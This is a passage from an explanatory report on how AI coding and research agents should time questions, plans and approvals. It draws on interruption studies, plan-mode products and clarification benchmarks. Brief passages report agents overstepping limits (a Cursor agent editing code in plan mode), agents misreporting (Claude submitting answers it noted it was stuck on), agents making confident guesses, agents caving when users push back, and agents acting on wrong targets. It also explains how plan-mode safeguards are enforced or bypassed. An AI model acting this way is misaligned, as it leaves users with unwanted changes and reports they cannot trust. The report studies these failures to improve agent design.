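| Errors per email | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress (1–20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1–20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Effort (1–20) | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

When interrupted, people spent about a tenth less time on the emails and made no more errors, but they reported more stress, frustration and effort. The researchers think that people who expect to lose time work faster to compensate. The 20 minutes participants spent on the emails already includes any delay in resuming work after an interruption, so they must have more than made up for that delay.

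The researchers subtracted the time spent on the supervisor's questions, so they did not necessarily show that people got through their inbox sooner. Part of the gain came from writing shorter emails. "Errors" were mainly typing and spelling mistakes, so an email that gave the wrong overtime figure in correct German would have scored well. The sessions lasted only about 20 minutes, so they don't show whether people can keep up the pace all day.

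*Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time*, a 2010 working paper, reports the opposite result, that interruptions make tasks take longer but don't affect stress, pressure or flow. Whether an interruption causes lost time or strain probably depends on the task and on how much slack people have. The cost formula in the previous section counts only minutes. If the owner hurries through the invoices to make up for the agent's questions, the formula may show almost no cost even though the questions caused strain.

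### Where the 23 minutes come from

The 23-minute figure that goes back to Gloria Mark's field research does not measure how long people need to regain their focus after an interruption, although productivity articles often say it does.

In an interview Gallup published in 2006, Mark described following office workers around and timing everything they did. People resumed 82% of their interrupted work on the same day, on average 23 minutes and 15 seconds after leaving it. They worked on about two other tasks in between, so that average includes time spent on other work as well as on the interruption.

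*No Task Left Behind?* reports on a study that observed 24 people at a computing and accounting services company for a total of more than 700 hours. The researchers grouped phone calls, emails and documents into "working spheres", which are projects or tasks with a common purpose. People spent an average of 11 minutes in a sphere before they switched or were interrupted, and interruptions ended 57% of these stretches. They did more than two other things before going back to the interrupted work.

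Mark gave the same explanation of a slightly different figure in a podcast with Cara Capuano of the University of California, Irvine. That gap was 25 and a half minutes, and each project in between lasted about 10 and a half. Two such projects take 21 minutes, which accounts for most of the gap. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how long people need to reorient themselves once they return. It also leaves out work that they didn't resume that day. The 2008 email experiment isn't a source for the figure either, because it didn't time recovery.

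Using the wrong figure would change an agent's behaviour. In the export-file example, the owner's answer saved an average of 24 minutes, before subtracting the time the interruption took. If each question took up 23 minutes of the owner's time instead of ten, asking at the start would save only one minute on average, and the agent might as well guess.

Fewer studies have examined recovery from interruptions in real offices than in laboratories. In *Coordinating the interruption of assembly workers in manufacturing*, Kolbeinsson, Thorvald and Lindblom (2017) name Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) as one of a few studies that observed interruptions in real settings.

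### Four ways to deliver an interruption

Designers can't always prevent interruptions, but they can decide who controls their timing. McFarlane distinguished four methods, using the example of a person steering an unmanned aircraft while eight software agents search for information that could affect its mission.

| Method | With the aircraft operator | With the owner of the customer records |
|---|---|---|
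| Immediate | An agent breaks in at once, and the operator must stop steering and deal with it | The question opens over the invoices and stays until the owner answers |
| Negotiated | An agent announces that it has something, and the operator decides when or whether to look | A small marker shows that a question is waiting |
| Mediated | A go-between, such as a handheld device, decides when agents may interrupt | A program holds the question until the owner finishes a batch of invoices |
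| Scheduled | Agents may interrupt only at set times, for instance every 15 minutes | Questions arrive at eleven and at four |

McFarlane compared them by having 36 people play a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch diplomats jumping from a building. Each jumper had to bounce three times, in three places, to be saved. Each round lasted four and a half minutes and had 59 jumpers and 80 interruptions. Each interruption was a small puzzle in which the player had to match a shape by its colour or its form. The puzzle hid the game, which kept running underneath.

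After an hour of practice, everyone played with all four methods. In the immediate version, each puzzle appeared as soon as it arose. In the negotiated version, the screen flashed for 150 milliseconds, and the player pressed a key to show or hide the waiting puzzles. The mediated version counted the jumpers on the screen and held puzzles back while there were many. Every 25 seconds, the scheduled version released the puzzles that had accumulated.

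| Measure | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Jumpers saved | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Key presses per jumper saved | Negotiated, mediated | Immediate, scheduled |
| Number of wrong matches | All except immediate | Immediate |
| Puzzles left undone | Immediate, mediated | Negotiated, scheduled |
| Time from a puzzle's arrival to its completion | Immediate | Negotiated, scheduled |
| Time spent on a puzzle once it was visible | Negotiated, scheduled | Immediate |
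| Switches between game and puzzles | Scheduled | Immediate |
| Players' preference | Negotiated, mediated | Immediate, scheduled |

McFarlane concluded that the negotiated method is best overall, except where small differences in timeliness are critical. There the immediate method is better.

In the mediated method, a program chose when to interrupt by counting jumpers. Players using it did not save statistically significantly more jumpers than players who were interrupted at once, and they saved fewer than players who chose their own moments. A better program might have closed the gap, but it would need to predict what the player was about to do.

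The design of the game put the scheduled method at a disadvantage. With 80 puzzles in 270 seconds, about seven piled up in every 25-second interval, and the player had to clear them all while unseen diplomats kept falling. Office work such as processing invoices can wait while someone answers questions. The result is therefore a reason not to pull someone away from work that can't pause, but much weaker evidence about a set time for questions in an ordinary office.

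Players made the most wrong matches under the immediate method, but they also completed more puzzles. Only the scheduled method had a reliably lower error rate per puzzle attempted than the immediate one. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that people give better answers when they can choose the moment.

Seventeen of the 36 players liked the negotiated method best, but nine ranked it third or last. Seven preferred the mediated method, six the immediate and five the scheduled, and one gave no usable ranking. Players tended to do best in the game with the method they preferred, which is a good argument for letting users choose how an agent reaches them.

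### When the interruption concerns the work itself

Robertson, Prabhakararao and colleagues, in *Impact of Interruption Style on End-User Debugging* (2004), studied interruptions meant to help with the task at hand. These are closer to an agent's questions than McFarlane's puzzles, which had nothing to do with the game. Thirty-eight business students looked for mistakes in two spreadsheets. The software could check whether a cell's value lay within an allowed range, and it drew attention to this feature and to suspicious values.

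For 16 students it used the negotiated method, with red circles that showed an explanation when the student pointed at them. The other 22 saw the same circles and also had to close pop-up boxes, an average of 46 per student.

| | Negotiated | With pop-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the feature answered correctly | 67% | 46% |
| Mistakes fixed per minute, first spreadsheet | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Mistakes fixed per minute, second spreadsheet | 0.26 | 0.16 |
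| Formulas edited, second spreadsheet | 16 | 10 |

The students who got the pop-ups understood the feature less well than those who didn't, and they fixed mistakes on the second spreadsheet 38% more slowly. The researchers had expected the pop-ups to teach the feature better, because each explanation came at the moment it applied.

The total number of actions did not differ reliably between the students with pop-ups and the others, but those with pop-ups edited fewer formulas and made more use of a button that generated test values. Following an error through several linked formulas means holding a lot in mind, and Robertson and colleagues suspect that students who kept losing their place switched to simpler checks. If so, an interruption can change the kind of work people attempt, which resumption lag does not measure.

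The students with pop-ups were also poor judges of their own work. In the other group, students' confidence that all the mistakes were gone correlated with whether they had fixed them, but with pop-ups there was no reliable correlation.

The researchers did not randomly assign students to the two groups. They took the negotiated group's data from an earlier experiment and recruited the pop-up group later. The students had similar backgrounds and received the same tutorial, but some other difference between the groups could have contributed to the result.

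An experiment with physical work had different results. Kolbeinsson and colleagues had 25 people mount wheels on pedal cars in a simulated factory, and sent messages to a device each person carried. To reply, participants had to walk to a terminal and enter a code. All four of McFarlane's methods slowed assembly by about the same amount. Immediate messages got the fastest replies, with no sign of extra errors on the cars, but participants called them stressful.

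Two features of the set-up probably helped. Fitting a wheel requires little memory, and a half-mounted wheel is a clear reminder of what to do next. The participants also kept some control, because a message could make noise but not take the car away. An immediate alert seems to do the most harm when it hides mentally demanding work.

### From people at screens to people with agents

McFarlane's methods concern when a question arrives during the person's work, while the three patterns compared here concern when it arises during the agent's work, so they can be combined in many ways. An agent that stops at an unclear step can open a dialog box over the owner's invoices or leave a marker for the owner to find. A request to approve a plan can come as a surprise or at a time the owner has set aside for it. Batching reduces the number of alerts, whichever method delivers them.

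The negotiated method's weakness is that answers come late, and this matters more with agents. In McFarlane's game an unanswered puzzle just waited, whereas an agent without an answer either sits idle or builds on a guess. If the agent has other work that doesn't depend on the answer, the owner might as well choose when to respond.

How well the old results transfer depends on what the person is doing. Someone who has just given the agent a task and is watching it work has no other task to resume, so an immediate question takes little more than the time to answer it. That removes most of the drawback of the immediate method, but the person gets nothing else done while they wait.

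Someone who has gone back to other work is in much the same position as the volunteers in the experiments. The important difference is that a news headline, a coloured shape and an order for hot dogs are self-contained, whereas an agent's question requires the owner to recall a job handed over perhaps two hours earlier. By Altmann and Trafton's account, the memory of that job has been fading too. The owner therefore faces two lags, one when turning to the agent's task and one when returning to the invoices.

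None of these experiments measured the first lag, but the model suggests that putting the missing cue into the question would shorten it. An owner who is asked only "File A or file B?" has to reconstruct the problem. A fuller question, such as "I'm importing your customers. One export has the later date, the other has the later orders. Which should I use?", takes longer to read but probably less time to answer.

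A person who runs several agents at once resembles the supervisors in Sasangohar and colleagues' review, who direct emergency services or military missions. Interruptions often bring these supervisors information they need to make decisions, so holding back every message can do harm. Their work also has few clear breakpoints, so a program that decides when to interrupt them has few cues to use. And the situation changes while they handle an interruption, so remembering where they left off isn't enough to resume their work.

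Supervisors of this kind need to know what changed. In one experiment covered by the review, participants in a simulated naval air warfare task could watch a fast replay of the period they had missed. They did worse than participants with no aid, apparently because watching it took time. A table of the important changes helped people spot them faster and more reliably. In a later simulated mission with unmanned aircraft, an interactive timeline of past events helped people recover faster and make better decisions. By analogy, a short list of what an agent has done since the person last looked should be more useful than a complete transcript, though agents' work on files and databases is harder to summarize than the movements of aircraft.

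The number of questions also grows with the number of agents. If ten agents on half-hour jobs each asked 1.7 questions, which is GPT-5.2's average when it asked at all, the owner would get a question about every 1.8 minutes. That is slightly more often than the supervisor's messages arrived in the email experiment.

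## Getting a whole plan approved before acting

An agent can replace many questions with one plan that the person approves before work starts. The person has more to read at once, but the plan usually arrives soon after they gave the instruction, while they still remember what they wanted.

### From exploring to editing

Makers of coding agents call this pattern plan mode. In Claude Code, the user turns it on with a keyboard shortcut or a command. Claude reads files, runs commands to explore the project, and shows the user a written plan. According to *Choose a permission mode*, a page in Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, the user can then approve the plan and let Claude work in auto mode, where a second model, called the classifier, checks its actions. They can also approve the plan but review each edit, send Claude back to planning with comments, or rewrite the plan in a text editor.

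In Claude Code's plan mode, the plan is an ordinary text file. Ronacher (2025), in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, examined the instructions used to produce it as of December 2025. The model had to read the code and ask the user questions, design an approach, check the design against the request, and write the plan. The plan had to be short enough to scan but detailed enough to carry out, and include only the recommended approach, so a user who reads it doesn't see the alternatives the model rejected.

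How a user approves the plan affects the rest of the job. Choosing auto mode encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions, so Claude is likely to guess at anything the plan leaves open. An optional setting also lets the user clear the planning conversation when approving the plan. Anything the user mentioned while planning is then lost unless Claude wrote it into the plan.

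By December 2026, Anthropic had made auto mode the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code. Users who want to approve a plan first therefore usually have to choose plan mode, although Ronacher found that the agent could also enter it by itself.

### What is blocked and what is only requested

The software around a model can block an edit, or the model's instructions can prohibit it. Instructions alone are often enough, but they won't stop the edit if the model misreads or ignores them.

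Ronacher concluded that Claude Code's plan mode relied on instructions to prevent changes. The model still had the tools for writing files, but it received repeated reminders not to change anything except the plan. Anthropic's current documentation describes a real block on changes until the user approves the plan. Either Anthropic has added this block since 2025 or Ronacher missed it.

Plan mode doesn't block edits in any session where Claude Code's bypass permissions mode, which skips nearly all checks, is available. This applies even if the user hasn't switched that mode on. One start-up option, for example, only adds it to the list of modes the user can cycle through.

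Shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system, are harder to sort than file edits because one command can both read and write. If auto mode is available, a classifier by default reviews each command Claude tries to run while planning and blocks those it rejects. If auto mode is unavailable, Claude Code runs commands from a built-in read-only list and asks the user about any others. The classifier can misjudge a command, so a command it allows during planning may still change something.

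The evidence suggests that plan mode in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies on an instruction not to change files. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Plan Mode Mechanics*, a developer's blog post from April, that nothing blocks Codex from writing files in plan mode. The post relies on another blog for this claim, but OpenAI's guidance is consistent with it. OpenAI advised people who wanted to plan without making changes to switch Codex to a read-only setting, and its *Slash commands in Codex CLI* lists that setting and plan mode as separate commands.

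Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, instead loses access to some of its tools while planning and can't modify the project's files (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026, *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*).

A bug report from a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, shows why a block is useful. In *Plan mode triggers code changes*, from early 2026, the user asked the agent to revise a plan. The agent changed the code instead, although it was still in plan mode. A single report doesn't establish how often this happened or whether Cursor has fixed it.

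In the customer-records job, blocking file edits would not be enough, because the agent can also change the database by sending it a command. If the owner gives the agent a read-only database login, it can't delete customer records during planning, regardless of its instructions or whether the classifier allows the command.

### Who edits the plan, and who asks first

In most of these products, the agent asks questions before it writes the plan. OpenAI's *Best practices* describes a plan mode that gathers context, asks clarifying questions and then builds the plan. A version of Codex's planning instructions, *plan prompt (#9975)*, told the model to ask many questions, but none that it could answer by running a read-only command. Under that rule, the agent should find the customer exports itself and ask the user who counts as a current customer. GitHub (2026) says its Copilot command-line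 agent also asks about a feature's scope and design decisions before it writes a plan.

Google's Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report, first proposes a plan. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cocoa* that the user can prompt it for a different plan before the research begins but can't take part in the work afterwards. OpenAI's equivalent product starts by asking clarifying questions. With either product, a user who dislikes the sources behind one part of the report has to run the whole search again.

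Two research systems give the user more control over the plan. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, a web-browsing agent of the same name that Microsoft researchers released for experiments. A lead agent asks a question if the request is unclear, then writes the plan as a list of steps in plain language. The user can edit the steps directly or ask for changes in a message, and work starts only when they press "Accept" or type the word. The researchers call this co-planning. They chose plain language because a plan written as a program would be harder for users to read, but their format can't express branches such as "if the shop is closed, try the next one".

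Feng and colleagues built Cocoa, a tool for scientists that works inside a document editor. The scientist highlights a question in their notes, and the agent offers several plans to choose from. The scientist can edit, add or delete steps, and assign each one to the agent or to themselves. If an edit makes the later steps pointless, Cocoa replaces them. The scientist can run the whole plan at once, or stop after each step to correct its output and change the remaining steps.

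| System | Before the user approves | Who can edit the plan | Do questions come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Software blocks edits, unless bypass permissions is available | The user directly, or Claude on request | Often; the 2025 instructions told the model to ask |
| Codex | Instructions tell the model not to make changes; a separate setting enforces this | Codex, on request | Yes |
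| Gemini Deep Research | The research has not begun | Gemini, on request | No, it starts with a plan |
| Magentic-UI | The work has not begun | The user directly, or the agent on request | Only if the agent finds the request unclear |
| Cocoa | No step runs until the user starts it | The user directly; Cocoa rewrites later steps if needed | No, the user picks from several plans |

In Cursor, as the bug report shows, the user can ask the agent to revise a plan with a further prompt.

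### What people did with editable plans

Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour. Each ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. Seven participants edited plans before the work started, mostly to add personal preferences. Five complained that plans were wordy or packed several ideas into one step.

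After approving a plan, ten of the 12 participants changed something about it while the agent was working, with mixed success. One complained that the agent stuck to its original idea after being told otherwise. Five wanted more clarifying questions when a task was underspecified, although the system was meant to ask whenever a request was unclear. In one aquarium run, the agent assumed the family lived outside Washington State. The family could have corrected that assumption before the search if the plan had stated it.

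The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether co-planning improved the results. A separate experiment with a simulated user did report accuracy on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. The agent answered 30.3% correctly alone and 51.9% with the simulated user, which had a human-written solution plan. But the simulated user could also help during the work, and it supplied the final answer in the 18% of tasks where the agent had none, so we don't know how much of the gain came from reviewing the plan.

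Feng and colleagues compared Cocoa with a chat assistant built on the same agent. Sixteen researchers used each system for a different question from their own projects. They found Cocoa easier to steer, giving it a median rating of 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3 for the chat assistant, and nobody rated Cocoa lower. Ratings for ease of use didn't differ reliably, and the median for usefulness was 3.5 for both.

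The participants edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed, about a third. They also added 12 steps and deleted four. The agent's other steps may have gone unchanged because they were good, or because the participants didn't look closely.

Participants often changed a plan because of what an earlier step had produced. One reran a paper search to cover preferred journals and conferences, then adjusted the steps that followed. Another worked one step at a time, because correcting the first step after a complete run would mean rerunning all the others. Seven of the 16 then used Cocoa for a week and kept more steps for themselves than they had in the lab, such as deciding on strategy and reading papers closely.

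Feng and colleagues see these results as a reason to mix planning with doing. But the experiment compared Cocoa only with chat, so it can't separate the benefit of an editable plan from the benefit of changing the plan midway. They acknowledge that this would need another comparison. Their participants were also exploring scientific literature, where part of the job is finding out what to look for, whereas the owner of the customer records knows roughly what the finished database should contain. Feng and colleagues also cite a 2025 plan-then-execute study in which people's involvement during the work improved results but was mentally demanding.

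Longer plans also take more work to review. Magentic-UI's plans had a median of two steps on three of the four benchmarks, short enough to check quickly. Mozannar and colleagues warn that editing may become too laborious as plans grow, and suggest grouping steps or marking the ones that need the user's attention.

### What a plan can settle

The agent's plan for the customer records contains these lines, though the owner sees only the left-hand column:

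| Line in the plan | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Import everyone who ordered in the past two years | A guess about what "current" means |
| Use the export with the later orders | A comparison of the two files |
| Convert dates and phone numbers to the new format | The settings of the new database |
| Delete the remaining old records | A guess about what "tidy up" means |

The plan lets the owner settle the goal, for example by adding people with service contracts, whom the first line leaves out. The owner can also change the approach, for example by asking the agent to import 50 customers first and show the result. And they can apply a constraint they already know. The mention of deletion in the last line might remind them of a rule that the firm keeps invoices for seven years, which they might not have thought of if the plan had only said "clean up the old database".

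Even this kind of knowledge can be about the method rather than the goal. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a charger for a Surface laptop. Searching Amazon is a reasonable plan, but the user may know that only Microsoft's own shop sells the official charger, and could then improve the plan even though the request was clear.

A plan can't settle questions that nobody knows about yet. When the agent imports the customers, the new database checks every firm's tax number against an official register and rejects 35 firms. Nothing in the exports showed that this would happen. The owner has to decide whether to leave those firms out, look up their numbers, or import them without one. The *JarvisBench* tasks depend on decisions like this.

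A trial import into a scratch database would have exposed the problem during planning, but an agent restricted to reading can't run one. Strict read-only exploration therefore protects the old records but leaves some problems undiscovered until the real import. The plan can still include a rule for them, such as "list every record that fails and leave it in the old database". That rule would cover the 35 firms without another question, but it would not help with a kind of problem neither the agent nor the owner had imagined.

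An owner is more likely to miss a wrong guess when it is stated in a plan than when the agent asks about it. The question "Who counts as current?" makes them think about the answer, while a plan relies on them to notice that the first line is wrong. In the earlier calculation, the guess about current customers led to an average of 24 minutes of rework. If the owner would spot a wrong guess half the time, the plan saves 12 of those minutes, slightly more than the ten it might take to read. If they would spot it only a third of the time, the plan saves eight, and its other lines would have to save at least two more to justify the review.

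### Are plan modes still useful?

In 2026, several developers wrote posts arguing that plan modes had stopped being useful or had never worked well. These are opinions based on their own projects, but they describe problems that the user studies didn't test.

Leth (2026), in *The model will hand you a confident plan for anything*, complains that considered and arbitrary choices read the same in a model's plan. The reader tidies the details and leaves the overall design alone. While Leth was building an app, Claude Code proposed storing the user's category list in the app's settings. This seemed sensible until Leth asked what would happen to someone with two devices. Settings didn't sync between devices, so the list had to move into the app's main data, which then needed several features the plan hadn't included.

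The four lines of the customer-records plan have the same fault. The agent checked which export had the later orders but made up the two-year limit, and it wrote both lines with equal confidence. Showing the owner the right-hand column of the table would help if the agent can tell which of its choices were guesses. Leth recommends asking for options and their drawbacks before there is a plan to review. Objecting afterwards is less reliable because, Leth finds, the model often abandons a correct position when a user pushes back.

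Takeuchi (竹内, 2026), a Japanese developer, reports a related problem with approval in *Claude CodeのPlan modeをやめてみる*, an article about giving up plan mode. Takeuchi found that Claude Opus 4.7's long, plausible plans were easy to approve without much thought. Each followed its own logic, so the code gradually filled with duplicate functions and inconsistent designs. Takeuchi blames the lack of fixed standards more than plan mode itself. Takeuchi replaced plan mode with a short instruction for Claude to ask one question at a time, with a recommended answer and alternatives, along with a set of files that recorded each decision for later work.

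Nadeem (2026) goes further in *Plan mode is dead*. Nadeem had built a coding app called Nuanced around planning. Users discussed the task, answered questions, then reviewed and approved a detailed specification before any coding began. Early users had little interest in the specification, which was long and tiring to read. The team added a guided tour, which put even more text on the screen. Nadeem also came to think that the strict order was wrong, because people learn what they want by trying something and looking at the result. As models improved, they also made more reasonable assumptions by themselves, which left less for the user to decide.

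Those who favour planning mostly argue that it saves work. Mozannar and colleagues point out that an agent may work for hours, so clearing up a misunderstanding beforehand takes much less work than correcting the finished job. OpenAI lists skipping the plan on complex tasks among the common mistakes of new Codex users, though it gives no figures and is recommending a feature of its own product. Vaughan (2026), in *Planning Mode in Practice*, also an opinion piece, considers plan mode invaluable for an ambiguous problem but a waste of time for a fix to a single file.

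The other argument for plans is that they keep people informed. Feng and colleagues note that someone who sees the steps in advance can pick out the risky ones and take over any step that involves passwords. An agent could instead reveal its steps one at a time and ask for approval at each, but Feng and colleagues expect that users would start approving by habit. One participant in the Magentic-UI study called co-planning their favourite part of the interface from a safety perspective.

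Nadeem's point about better models holds for only some lines of a plan. A stronger model is more likely to pick the right export and convert the dates properly, so the owner gains little by checking those lines. But it still can't determine whether the owner counts a service-contract holder as a current customer if nothing in the files shows this. Takeuchi also found that a stronger model carries out a mistaken plan more completely. This favours a shorter plan, limited to the decisions only the owner can make.

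The evidence is mixed on whether planning should be separate from doing. The researchers who used Cocoa benefited from changing their plans as results came in, but agents in *SWE-Clar* did better when they finished asking questions before coding. The two results are compatible if the requirements are best settled early and the method can change later. The client in *SWE-Clar* had fairly stable requirements, while Cocoa's users were still working out what they wanted to know. Existing products allow some movement between planning and acting. A Claude Code user can return to plan mode after approving a plan, and a Codex user can do so when no task is running.

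Nadeem agrees that people need to understand what their agents are building, and thinks this matters more than ever when several agents are at work. The disagreement is about whether reading a plan gives them that understanding. After answering the questions one at a time, Takeuchi could explain the reasons for the app's design, having chosen each part of it. That took about 20 questions and 40 minutes for a small app that tracks personal subscriptions.

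## Stopping in the middle of a task to ask

If the approved plan has no rule for the 35 firms whose tax numbers the new database rejects, the agent can either guess what to do with them or stop and ask. Asking a useful question takes six steps, and the agent can fail at any of them.

| Step | With the 35 firms | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the gap | The import log lists 35 rejections | The agent sees "import finished" and moves on |
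| Judge whether it matters | Some of the firms may be large customers | The agent treats 35 missing firms as a detail |
| Look for the answer | Old invoices may show the correct numbers | The agent asks without looking, or invents a rule from what it finds |
| Word the question | "Should I leave these 35 firms out, or import them without a tax number?" | "How should I handle errors?" |
| Wait | The agent checks the other customers in the meantime | The agent sits idle, or the owner edits the old records before replying |
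| Use the answer | The agent imports the firms and corrects the customer count in its report | The agent imports the firms but leaves the old count |

### Noticing the gap

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* mainly tests the first step. Its researchers planted three to five gaps in each of 300 tasks, half of them code repairs and half SQL database queries. An agent could ask a simulated person questions. If a question targeted a planted gap, the person supplied the missing detail, and otherwise said only that the question was irrelevant. The researchers kept a task only if reference models almost never solved it without asking.

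The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, the share of gaps it asked about, and the share of its questions that were relevant.

| Model | Tasks | Solved with complete information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps asked about | Relevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SQL | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | SQL | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
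| GPT-5.4 | SQL | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | SQL | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Code | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Code | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | Code | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Code | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% |

The fall from 91% to 39% exaggerates how poorly Claude noticed gaps. A typical SQL task had four gaps, and an agent failed if it missed any of them. If Claude had a 61% chance of catching each gap independently, it would catch all four in 14% of attempts. With three attempts per task, it would catch all four at least once on 36% of tasks, which is close to the 39% it achieved.

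All four models asked about few of the gaps in the code tasks. The researchers suggest that models use their broad knowledge of general engineering practice to fill such gaps with confident guesses, whereas a database query often depends on a company's own definitions, which are easier to recognise as missing.

Claude found most of the SQL gaps only by inspecting the database and the business notes. When the researchers removed its tools for doing this, it asked about 11% of the gaps, down from 61%. They present this as evidence that agents must begin working before they can know what to ask. But inspecting a database changes nothing in it, so an agent could find many of the same gaps while preparing a plan. The result therefore supports reading before asking more strongly than it supports acting before asking.

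An agent that notices a gap doesn't always ask about it. In 45% of the cases that the researchers classed as alignment failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also tested whether models ask when they don't need to. They had GPT-4o write short summaries of 500 real software issues, leaving out details such as error messages. Each model received either the full issue or the summary. They used a neutral prompt, which allowed the model to ask if anything was unclear, and a strong one, which described asking as critical to success.

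| Model | Needless questions, neutral | Missed gaps, neutral | Needless questions, strong | Missed gaps, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 97% | 6% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30% | 31% | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

"Needless questions" is the share of full issues on which the model asked something, and "missed gaps" is the share of summaries on which it didn't. With the strong prompt, Llama asked questions on nearly every issue and DeepSeek on almost none. Only Claude Sonnet 4 got better at telling full issues from summaries without asking more needless questions. These models are old. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also counted only questions asked in the first three turns, so a model that explored for ten turns before asking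 would have been counted as missing the gap.

### When is a question worth asking?

Suppose the agent has noticed the 35 firms and can't find valid tax numbers for them. It could import them without numbers, leave them out, or ask. Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, analysed this kind of choice in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper on software that shares control with its user. He compared the expected utility of acting, asking and doing nothing at different probabilities that the user wants the action.

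The values below are made-up numbers of minutes the owner saves or loses compared with leaving the firms out. A correct import saves 30 minutes of typing, a wrong one takes 60 minutes to clean up, and a question takes 10 minutes.

| | The owner wants the firms imported | The owner doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Import them | +30 | −60 |
| Ask, then do as the owner says | +20 | −10 |
| Leave them out | 0 | 0 |

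If p is the probability that the owner wants them imported, the expected values are:

- import: 30p − 60(1 − p) = 90p − 60
- ask: 20p − 10(1 − p) = 30p − 10
- leave out: 0

Asking is better than leaving the firms out when 30p − 10 > 0, which means p is above 1/3. Importing is better than asking when 90p − 60 > 30p − 10, which means p is above 5/6. So the agent should leave the firms out if p is below 33%, import them if it is above 83%, and ask in between.

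More generally, let B be the benefit of a correct action, L the loss from a wrong one and K the time a question takes. The lower threshold is K/B and the upper is 1 − K/L. If a wrong import sent out invalid invoices and took 600 minutes to fix, the upper threshold would rise from 83% to 98%, so the agent would need to be almost certain before acting alone. The lower threshold would not change. If the owner is busier, K rises and the range in which the agent should ask narrows from both ends. Once a question takes 20 minutes, the two thresholds meet at 2/3 and the agent should never ask.

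Agents often use a simpler rule with a single fixed threshold. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) prompts a model to rate its uncertainty about the request from 0 to 1 before each action. A rating of 0.5 means the request leaves open a choice on which the user probably has an unstated preference. If the rating reaches the threshold, the model must ask. This rule is easy to implement, but the rating doesn't depend on the consequences of a mistake. If the rating were the chance of a wrong guess, the right threshold for the 35 firms would be K/L, which is 0.17 when a mistake takes an hour to fix and 0.017 when it takes ten hours.

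Some evidence suggests that agents don't adjust enough for the stakes by themselves. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) used 69 families of server-administration tasks based on real incidents, and varied how clear the instruction was, how clearly it identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. Across versions of Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, ambiguity about the target was the main source of actions on the wrong target, while cues about possible damage had only a weak effect.

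### Calculating the value of each question

The two thresholds cover a single action that the user either wants or doesn't. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, extend the idea to many possible intentions and many possible questions. Their method works like this:

1. The language model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability.
2. It finds the action with the highest expected utility under those probabilities.
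3. For each candidate question, it predicts the possible answers and how likely each one is, then re-estimates the probabilities as if it had heard that answer.
4. It works out how much better its best action would be, on average, after the answer. This is Howard's value of information.
5. It subtracts the cost of asking. If the best question still has a positive value, the agent asks it and starts again. Otherwise it acts.

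They tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease from real conversations between doctors and patients, picking the flight a user would prefer, and shopping online from a vague request. A correct animal guess earned 1 point and a correct diagnosis earned 10. With the same penalty per question, the agent kept asking questions longer when diagnosing, several rounds past the point where a confidence threshold would have stopped it.

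For the two guessing tasks combined, Dong and colleagues compared their method with the best of several simpler rules, each tuned separately for every cost. The results for Gemini were:

| Cost of a question | Value of information | Best simpler rule | What that rule was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Ask until 90% confident |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | Ask until 90% confident |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Always ask five questions |
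| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Ask until 50% confident |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | Never ask |

The method did better than the simpler rules at the three lower penalties for asking, even though the rules had the advantage of tuning, but worse at the two higher ones. At a penalty of 0.20 it would have done better by never asking, and an accurate calculation should have led it to do so. The likely reason is that the model's probabilities were wrong, since an agent that overestimates what it will learn from a question asks too often. Dong and colleagues found the probabilities reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases.

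The costs and scores in the table also seem to be on different scales. When the cost per question rose from 0.05 to 0.10, the score for always asking five questions should have fallen by 0.25. It fell by 2.75, from 3.65 to 0.90, which is eleven times as much. The comparison within each row is still informative, but the costs don't correspond to any real amount of a user's time.

All four tests end with a single decision, and the agent loses nothing by asking its questions in a different order. An agent in the middle of the customer-records job would also have to account for the work that a late answer would undo. Dong and colleagues treat every question as equally burdensome, too, though the tenth probably annoys a user more than the first.

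Telling the model to ask when it was unsure worked better than not asking, but consistently worse than the more structured rules. Most agents today rely on a similar instruction.

### Looking before asking

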